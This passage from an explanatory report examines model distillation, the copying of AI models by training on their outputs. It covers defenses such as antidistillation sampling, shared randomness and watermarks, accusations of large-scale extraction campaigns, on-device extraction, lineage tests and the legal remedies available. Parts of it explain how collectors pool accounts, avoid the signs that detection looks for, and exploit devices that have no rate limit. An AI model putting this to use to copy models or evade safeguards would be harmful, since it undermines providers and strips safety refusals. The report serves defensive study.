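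DOGe retrains the target's last layer, which turns internal activations into a score for each word, so that the target's answers stay useful to readers but mislead a model trained on them. Trace rewriting does not change the target; a language model rewrites each complete answer before the customer sees it. The table gives the copies' average accuracy, in percent, on the benchmark's six tests.

| Attack | No defense | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
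|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |

The defenses lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across the nine combinations. Only one combination, ADS against QEDKS, had an effect larger than 2.8 points, the gap between two plain copies in another part of the benchmark that used the same models and budget. ADS also made the QEDKS copy less like the target, lowering its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, while DOGe raised it to 0.180. Only trace rewriting lowered accuracy against all three attacks, each time by less than a point.

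Liu and colleagues tested each defense at one setting and measured its effect on copies, but not on the quality of the target's own answers. Stronger settings might protect the model better but serve customers less well. ADS occasionally chooses a worse word and needs computing time to run the proxy. DOGe changes the model for everyone. Rewriting requires generating text a second time for every request, and the rewritten letter could lose a condition that the original had right.

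The owner of a customized public model might get more from ADS than these results suggest. A copyist will probably start from the same public base, so the owner has a good idea of which proxy to use. The benchmark didn't test this, since its targets and copies had different bases.

None of the three methods can hide a rule that every correct answer has to follow, such as the insurance model's rule against admitting liability on a disputed claim.

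### Answering with more than one adapter

Wang and colleagues proposed protecting secret adapters by answering each query with one of two adapters that disagree as much as possible. This defense hurt KnockoffNets far more than StolenLoRA, probably because the two attacks send different pictures. Two accurate bird classifiers have to agree on most real photographs of birds, so they can disagree mainly on other pictures. KnockoffNets sends mostly other pictures and gets contradictory labels, whereas StolenLoRA generates pictures of birds. Like detectors, the defense therefore works best against attackers whose queries look least like real use.

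This would be awkward to apply to text. If the two adapters differed only in wording, a copy could learn both styles along with the rules they share. If they differed in substance, two policyholders with the same claim could get different decisions.

### Sharing the randomness between accounts

Diao and colleagues propose a defense, lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), that leaves the model and its probabilities unchanged. It alters only the random numbers that the model uses to choose among possible words. A generated answer can be written as

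x = G(q, ε)

where q is the prompt, ε stands for the random numbers and G is a fixed calculation. Normally, the provider draws a new ε for every request. In the simplest version of LADS, which leaves out the prompt, the provider derives ε from a secret key and the number of requests the account has made so far. An account's first and second requests get unrelated random numbers, but every account's first request gets the same ones.

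Each account therefore receives answers with the usual probabilities, independent of its earlier answers. Someone who pools answers from many accounts gets duplicates. With 50 accounts and 200 requests from each, the collector has 10,000 answers but only 200 different ones. The gap between a model's average loss on its training data and on new data typically shrinks in proportion to

1/√n

where n is the number of independent examples. With K accounts and T requests from each, n falls from KT to T, so the bound on the gap grows by a factor of √K, or about 7 for 50 accounts.

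In the full version, the provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts each account's requests within each group. If two accounts ask about water damage, the provider would use the same random numbers to answer each account's third question on the subject. The answers can still differ because the questions differ, so the collector loses less than in the simple case.

Diao and colleagues tested LADS on image generation, math and programming. In the language experiments, they trained three smaller models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families on outputs from a large Qwen model. The smaller models did worse on math and programming tests when those outputs were generated with LADS than with ordinary sampling.

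LADS hinders copying most when the copyist wants many answers to similar prompts. As discussed earlier, a copyist with a limited budget usually gains more from new prompts, and LADS does not make those less informative. It also has no effect on a service that always returns the most likely answer, because such a service uses no random numbers. Honest customers lose nothing if each has one account, but a firm whose employees have separate accounts could find their answers to similar questions oddly alike.

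### The campaigns against Claude

The best-documented accusations of large-scale copying concern closed models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which may not look unusual for a working programmer.

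| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, rewording of politically sensitive queries |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Moonshot also makes Kimi K3, Tenet's base model. DeepSeek collected answers to imitate, but it also used some prompts to have Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. Those grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

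Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Individual prompts were often harmless, but thousands of variations on one request, spread over hundreds of coordinated accounts, formed a pattern.

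This kind of evidence can link accounts in a way that PRADA, SEAT and MMD can't, but outsiders can't check it because the post doesn't publish the underlying records. The post also includes no reply from the three companies or China's government. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports US export controls on advanced chips. It argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for those controls, because both training and large-scale collection require chips. Anthropic therefore has a commercial and a political interest in the accusation, though neither makes the accusation false.

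In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already accused. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described this extraction as the core of the companies' development strategy.

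The agencies can compare evidence across providers better than a single company can, but they represent a government that is competing with China over AI. Their executive summary gives one rough total for all six companies and includes no reply from any of them or from Beijing. The amount collected also can't show that distillation is the core of a company's strategy. Showing that would require comparing models trained with and without the collected data, or examining the companies' training records.

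### Anthropic's 90 to 99% reduction

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. It also raised the concern that companies release distilled models without comparable safeguards. This is consistent with the loss of refusals in some of the experimental copies.

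Anthropic measured a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Reasoning tokens are only part of the data a copy could use.

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, explains why the measures concentrate on reasoning traces. In Anthropic's own tests, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, or 8.6 points lower. Without the starting model's score, we can't tell how much of the improvement from training was lost by using summaries.

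许 describes three layers of defense:

- "Preserved thinking" stops affected accounts from editing Claude's record of a conversation, and there are limits on which models and organizations can read a reasoning trace.
- A two-stage classifier detects and blocks attempts to extract the reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.
- Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for blocked requests when the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

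Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. On several models, preserved thinking applied only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic has extended it to all API accounts, including those that use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

These measures also burden honest customers. Some developers have to update their software. If the 0.1% is a share of honest requests, a business that sends 10,000 requests a day could have up to 10 blocked and still pay for them. 许 reports that Anthropic told customers and competitors it had given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. That lends the effort some credibility, since doing nothing would have been more profitable in the short run.

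The 90 to 99% figure is Anthropic's own measure of its product's effectiveness. It can include only the collection that Anthropic recognizes, so a collector who went unnoticed would look like a success. It also excludes final answers, which are useful for training a copy too. Some collectors may have switched to other providers, and Anthropic warned that attackers would turn to less protected models unless the rest of the industry acted.

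Cutting the data by 99% can also reduce what a copy learns by much less than 99%. In the NaturalThoughts experiments, a Llama model trained on 1,000 reasoning traces got 60% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond, and 47% on MATH500, that it got from 100,000 traces. A collector left with 1% of millions of traces could have more than enough for similar gains, though learning to carry out long programming tasks may take more.

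### What carries over to a customized public model

In all these cases, both the base model and its fine-tuning were secret. Someone copying a model like Tenet, whose base is public, may need far fewer answers. A collection of 10,000 exchanges is less than a thousandth of the volume Anthropic reported in February.

The signs that exposed the large campaigns would be weaker at that size. The copier would not need thousands of accounts, and one busy law firm could plausibly send as many requests as the copier does. A small provider also sees only its own traffic and may have no team to investigate it. But it may have only a few dozen customers, all under contract and known by name, so it could more easily ask about an unexplained rise in use.

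### When the target runs on the attacker's device

Some companies put a model on the customer's own laptop or phone so that it works offline or keeps private data off the internet. Suppose the insurer gives its model to adjusters this way, with the weights sealed in secure hardware. An adjuster who wants to copy the model can still read every answer. No server records the prompts, so the insurer may never learn about the collection, and it has no account to suspend if it does.

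It also no longer controls the query budget. The time needed depends on how fast the device writes:

| Speed | 10,000 answers of 800 tokens | 10,000 answers of 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per second | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 50 tokens per second | 1.9 days | 19 days |
| 500 tokens per second | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |

These times exclude reading the prompts, which would matter for long claim files. After buying the device, the attacker pays only for electricity, so charging for suspicious requests no longer deters them. Earlier tests of secure hardware assumed a small query budget, which is unrealistic for a device that can run day and night.

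LADS doesn't serve its purpose when the model runs on a user's own device. It weakens collections of outputs pooled from many accounts but guarantees that a single account receives ordinary, independent answers. The owner of one device is like a single account with no rate limit, so an owner who wants to copy the model benefits from that guarantee. LADS also relies on the provider to keep the secret key and count requests across accounts, which an offline device can't do.

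Defenses that alter a model's answers can still be used when the model runs on a user's device. DOGe is the easiest to ship because its changes are already in the weights. ADS would need a proxy model on the device, and trace rewriting would need a second round of generation. Either would slow down an ordinary laptop. In the benchmark, none of the three defenses consistently prevented a useful copy, even when the provider ran the target model.

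Secure hardware could count the model's answers and stop it at a limit. If the insurer allowed 100 letters a day, collecting 10,000 would take 100 days. A lower limit would slow the copyist further but could also block an honest adjuster who needs many letters the day after a storm. The insurer could require the device to report its use before continuing, but the model would then need a network connection, and the reports could expose information that the customer wanted to keep on the device.

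## Proving that a model was trained on another's outputs

An owner who can't stop someone from copying a model may still want to prove that it was copied. This is harder when the models share a base. The insurer's model, a copy of it and every other product built on the same public weights share much of their knowledge and behavior, so a model that was never trained on the insurer's letters can still closely resemble the insurer's model. A useful test has to distinguish such a model from a copy.

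One solution is to hide a statistical mark in the target's answers. The public base never had the mark, so other models built on it shouldn't either, unless they trained on marked text.

### How a copy inherits a watermark

A common type of text watermark changes how often a model chooses certain words. Before the model generates each token, the provider uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a random-looking part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token.

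Suppose the insurer's model has written "We must" and is equally likely to continue with "deny" or "decline". If only "decline" is green and δ is 2, its probability rises to e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. After a different pair of words, "deny" may be green instead. Readers wouldn't notice a pattern, because either word is acceptable.

A copy trained on enough of these letters learns to favor "decline" after "We must". Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, call this effect radioactivity. The preference is weaker in the copy than in the target. It appears only after word sequences from the training data, because the green lists for different sequences are unrelated.

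To test a suspect model, the owner gives it many contexts and counts how often its next token is green. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a convenient method for an owner who can run the suspect model's weights. The owner feeds marked text through the model and checks whether its top prediction at each position is green.

If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, a model that never encountered the mark should choose green tokens about that often. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a simple limit on the probability that such a model would reach a green share of g or more by chance:

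p ≤ exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

where n is the number of tokens scored. Suppose γ is 50% and the suspect chooses green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 tokens, the limit is exp(−0.8), or 45%, which is no evidence of copying. With 10,000 tokens, it is exp(−8), or about 1 in 3,000.

This calculation works for any base the suspect uses, because the key is random and independent of it. But 1 in 3,000 is not the probability that the suspect is innocent. An owner who tests 100 innocent models at this threshold has about a 3% chance of accusing at least one of them.

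The formula also requires independent observations, a condition that repeated text can violate. A suspect model may repeat a green phrase from the prompt without having trained on marked text. When Sander and colleagues left such repeats in, their text-only test produced an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never trained on marked text. Removing the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected from a valid test.

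### How much marked text the test needs

Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked examples in different proportions and trained a Llama 1 model on each mixture. They used a different base model so that sharing a base couldn't bias the results.

| What the owner can see of the suspect | Owner kept the copyist's queries and answers | Owner has no such record |
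|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% marked data gives p below 10⁻³⁰ | 5% gives p below 10⁻⁵ |
| Text only | 1% gives p below 10⁻¹⁰ | Roughly 10% gives p below 10⁻⁵ |

Five percent of the data is about 700,000 tokens, or fewer than 900 letters of 800 tokens, so even a modest copying attempt might leave a detectable trace if the owner can get the suspect model's weights. The text-only test takes more work. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens from the suspect model and scored 600,000 of them, which they estimate would take around 10,000 queries. That is about as many as an ambitious copyist would send to the target.

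Training an adapter weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. With 10,000 scored tokens and access to the weights, the p-value was about 10⁻³² after full fine-tuning and 10⁻¹¹ after training an adapter. The signal also weakens when more preceding tokens determine the green list. In a text-only test on copies trained entirely on marked text, the typical p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the copy has fewer chances to learn which tokens follow them.

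A more recent watermark, for models that send each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks, also survived training with an adapter. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), text from a Llama 3 copy trained on 40,000 marked passages triggered the watermark test 79 to 81% of the time. Text from control copies, trained on unmarked answers to the same prompts, triggered it 1.3 to 1.4% of the time. This was above the intended false alarm rate of 1%, so the paper recommends using such control copies to set the threshold.

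### GINSEW and antidistillation fingerprinting

Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, hide a wave in the target's probabilities. Their method, GINSEW, divides the vocabulary into two random groups and uses a secret key to turn each input into a number t between 0 and 1. If Q is the first group's total probability, GINSEW changes it to

( Q + ε[1 + cos(ft)] ) / (1 + 2ε)

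where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength. With ε at 0.2 and Q at 50%, the first group's probability varies between 36% and 64% depending on the input. A copy learns a fainter version of the wave. The owner plots the copy's word choices against t and divides the strength of the wave at the secret frequency by the average strength at other frequencies. Zhao and colleagues treat a ratio above 5 as evidence of copying.

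In their tests on small translation and story-writing models, this ratio was higher for all 20 copies than for any of the 30 models trained from scratch on ordinary data. The method worked well when at least half of a copy's training data carried the mark. They assumed that a neutral third party could examine both models, although in one translation test the copy's text alone gave a ratio of 8.35.

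Antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP), the method of Xu and colleagues, keeps the green list but chooses more carefully which words to promote. It adapts the mathematics of antidistillation sampling to make copies easier to recognize instead of less capable. If a proxy model gives a token probability q, and all green tokens together have probability L, ADFP changes the token's logit in proportion to

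q(1 − L) if the token is green, and −qL if it is not

Suppose the proxy gives "decline" 40%, "reject" 10% and "deny" 50%, and only the first two are green. The changes are proportional to +0.20, +0.05 and −0.25. An ordinary watermark would promote "decline" and "reject" equally, but ADFP promotes "decline" more because it is likelier. Likely words are easier for a copy to learn and do less damage to the answer.

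Xu and colleagues trained 100 copies on marked answers to school math problems and 100 on unmarked ones. In the hardest version of the test, they saw only the copies' text, didn't have the copies' training data, and used a proxy from a different model family. ADFP identified 55% of the marked copies without flagging any unmarked ones, compared with 24% for an ordinary watermark. They set the threshold using the same 200 copies, so the absence of false alarms is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, no false alarms in 100 would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

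The fingerprint also makes the target less accurate. The target solved 67% of the problems at the strength used in this test and about 80% at a weaker setting. Xu and colleagues suggest marking answers only for customers suspected of copying. The owner would then depend on query detectors to identify them, and these almost never recognized realistic prompts in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues.

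### What survived in the benchmark

Liu and colleagues tested ADFP, GINSEW and radioactivity on copies made with 1,000 queries, and they report scores rather than detection rates. The table gives p-values for the two green-list methods, converted where necessary. A small p-value is strong evidence of the mark.

| Method and attack | Copy trained on unmarked answers | Copy trained on marked answers |
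|---|---|---|
| ADFP, plain fine-tuning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ADFP, SODA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ADFP, QEDKS | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Radioactivity, plain fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Radioactivity, SODA | 0.028 | 0.18 |
| Radioactivity, QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

At the usual 5% threshold, ADFP would identify none of the marked copies. Radioactivity would identify one of the three, but it would also flag two of the three unmarked copies. For the unmarked QEDKS copy, its p-value is about 1 in 38 million, although there was no watermark to find. That copy had trained on the target's answers, so flagging it would be correct, but a test that detects a nonexistent watermark could also flag an innocent model with an equally low p-value. Repeated text may be the cause, since it strongly distorted Sander and colleagues' results.

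With or without the watermark, all of GINSEW's ratios were below 10⁻¹⁹, far under its threshold of 5. Liu and colleagues see the clearest separation between the two cases with QEDKS, but differences between numbers this small are probably meaningless.

The benchmark gave these methods little signal to detect. Its radioactivity watermark used four preceding tokens, the setting that left only a weak trace in the original paper. The copy made by plain fine-tuning also received few updates, so it can't have absorbed much of the watermark. The results still matter because someone who starts from the target's own base may also train on few of the target's answers.

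None of the marks made copying much harder. They changed the copies' accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 points and had little effect on fidelity. Rewriting the target's answers before training tends to weaken the signal a copy inherits, but it also makes the copy less like the target and often less accurate.

### Lineage tests and their controls

A watermark can't prove that a model was trained on answers collected before the owner introduced the watermark, as *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out. Lineage tests need no advance preparation because they compare how two finished models behave.

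*DuFFin* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) combines two comparisons between models. The first uses a specially trained encoder to convert both models' responses to a secret set of safety and reasoning prompts into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the lists are. The second counts how often the models choose different answers to multiple-choice questions from many fields. Together, the comparisons identified fine-tuned and compressed versions of four public models almost perfectly.

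However, these versions descended from the protected model's own weights and mostly had to be distinguished from models in other families. The insurer's problem is different because its model, the copy and the innocent products are all related. When tested on a distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, DuFFin matched it to Qwen2.5-14B, the base that supplied its starting weights, and did not identify DeepSeek's R1, the teacher that generated its training answers.

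For the insurer, a fair test would need several kinds of control model:

- the untuned base and its public chat version
- models that other companies fine-tuned from the same base for insurance work
- models trained from that base on the same prompts, but with another model's answers

In DuFFin's multiple-choice test, the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the target more often than any copy did. Liu and colleagues used the first kind of control in this test, along with two other public chat models. A copy scored higher than a model not trained on the target's outputs in only 2 of the 12 possible pairings, when guessing would give about 6. The chat version probably scored so high because it had been through its developer's chat training, as the target had, whereas the copies started from the raw base.

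### Subtracting the base

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, remove the base's influence directly. They measure how well the suspect predicts a possible teacher's answers, then subtract how well an earlier version of the suspect predicts them. For an answer y to a prompt x, the score is

loss of the earlier version on y − loss of the suspect on y

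Suppose the public base has an average loss of 1.3 per token on the insurer's letters and the suspect has 0.9. On letters from a rival's model, the base has 1.2 and the suspect has 1.1. The suspect improves on the base by 0.4 on the insurer's letters but by only 0.1 on the rival's, so the insurer's model is more likely to be its teacher.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 students on answers from three known teachers, then used the test to pick each student's teacher from four candidates. It was right for all 19. Without subtracting the earlier version's loss, the same measure was right for only 2.

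The method suits a customized public model because anyone can download the earlier version. But it requires token probabilities from the suspected model, which a closed service may not provide. Choosing the likeliest of four teachers is also easier than deciding whether any of them was involved. Rawat and colleagues conclude that one was involved only if the leading candidate beats the runner-up by a set margin on two separate sets of prompts.

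If an innocent company fine-tuned the same base on its own insurance letters, its model would also get better at predicting the insurer's letters. If the other candidates were general chatbots, the test could easily misidentify the insurer's model as the teacher. The insurer would need to include other insurance models among the candidates, and its rivals may not cooperate.

Another approach is to train many models on the teacher's outputs and many without them, then see which group the suspect resembles. In *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026), single examples barely distinguished the two groups, but combining evidence from many examples separated them perfectly. The first group had learned from the teacher's worked reasoning and the second from reference answers, so the test may partly have detected that difference in style. According to the paper, a raw combined score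 also can't limit the rate of false accusations.

### Contracts and law

Proof of copying matters legally only if the person who copied the model broke a rule. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms of service forbid customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and the insurer could write a similar ban into its contracts. A watermark could show that a model was trained on the insurer's letters, but not who collected them or whether that person had accepted the terms. Someone who trained on letters that a customer had posted online may not have agreed to any terms.

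Giving each customer a different key would help identify the source, but the insurer would then have to correct for the number of keys it tried. With 50 customers, a result that would occur by chance 1 time in 3,000 for a single key would occur about 1 time in 60 for at least one of the 50 keys.

US courts have also not settled how far a contract can restrict the use of outputs. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed contract claims by X, the social media company, against Bright Data, which had scraped public posts. The judge held that the claims conflicted with federal copyright law. Someone who copied a model could make the same argument against a contractual ban on training on its outputs, though a negotiated contract for a private service might be easier to enforce than a public website's terms.

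The base model's license protects the base's developer and doesn't give the insurer a claim against someone who copied its fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B's license, Apache 2.0, places no limits on training with the model's outputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 license allows such training, but anyone who distributes the resulting model has to put "Llama" at the start of its name. A lineage test like DuFFin may be good enough for a developer to enforce its license terms.

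Trade secret law might protect the fine-tuning, but a copyist could argue that querying a model is reverse engineering, which is not by itself an improper way to learn a secret under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act. The insurer's best precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect a large part of a database of life insurance quotes could be improper, even though the public could look up any individual quote. In 2025, OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a competitor, alleging that it had used crafted prompts to extract hidden instructions from OpenEvidence's model. Courts have not settled whether ordinary questions become improper when they violate a service's terms, or whether behavior that a company sells to customers can remain a secret.

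Copyright is probably a weaker basis for a claim. A federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in 2025 that US copyright law requires a human author, so the insurer may not own any copyright in letters its model wrote without substantial human input. Copyright can protect human-written text, though. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence for using Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions to train a competing legal search tool. Ross appealed. Sander and colleagues mention the further question of whether a model trained on another's outputs is a derivative work of that model.

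The EU's AI Act may make watermarks more common because it requires many providers to add machine-detectable marks to AI-generated text. Lawmakers wanted to help people recognize such text, but a statistical watermark could also reveal which models had trained on it.

In a US lawsuit, a statistical test would mainly have to help justify bringing the suit. The insurer could then ask the court to order the other side to hand over its training data and query records, which would be far better evidence than a p-value. A false positive could still put an innocent company through an expensive investigation.
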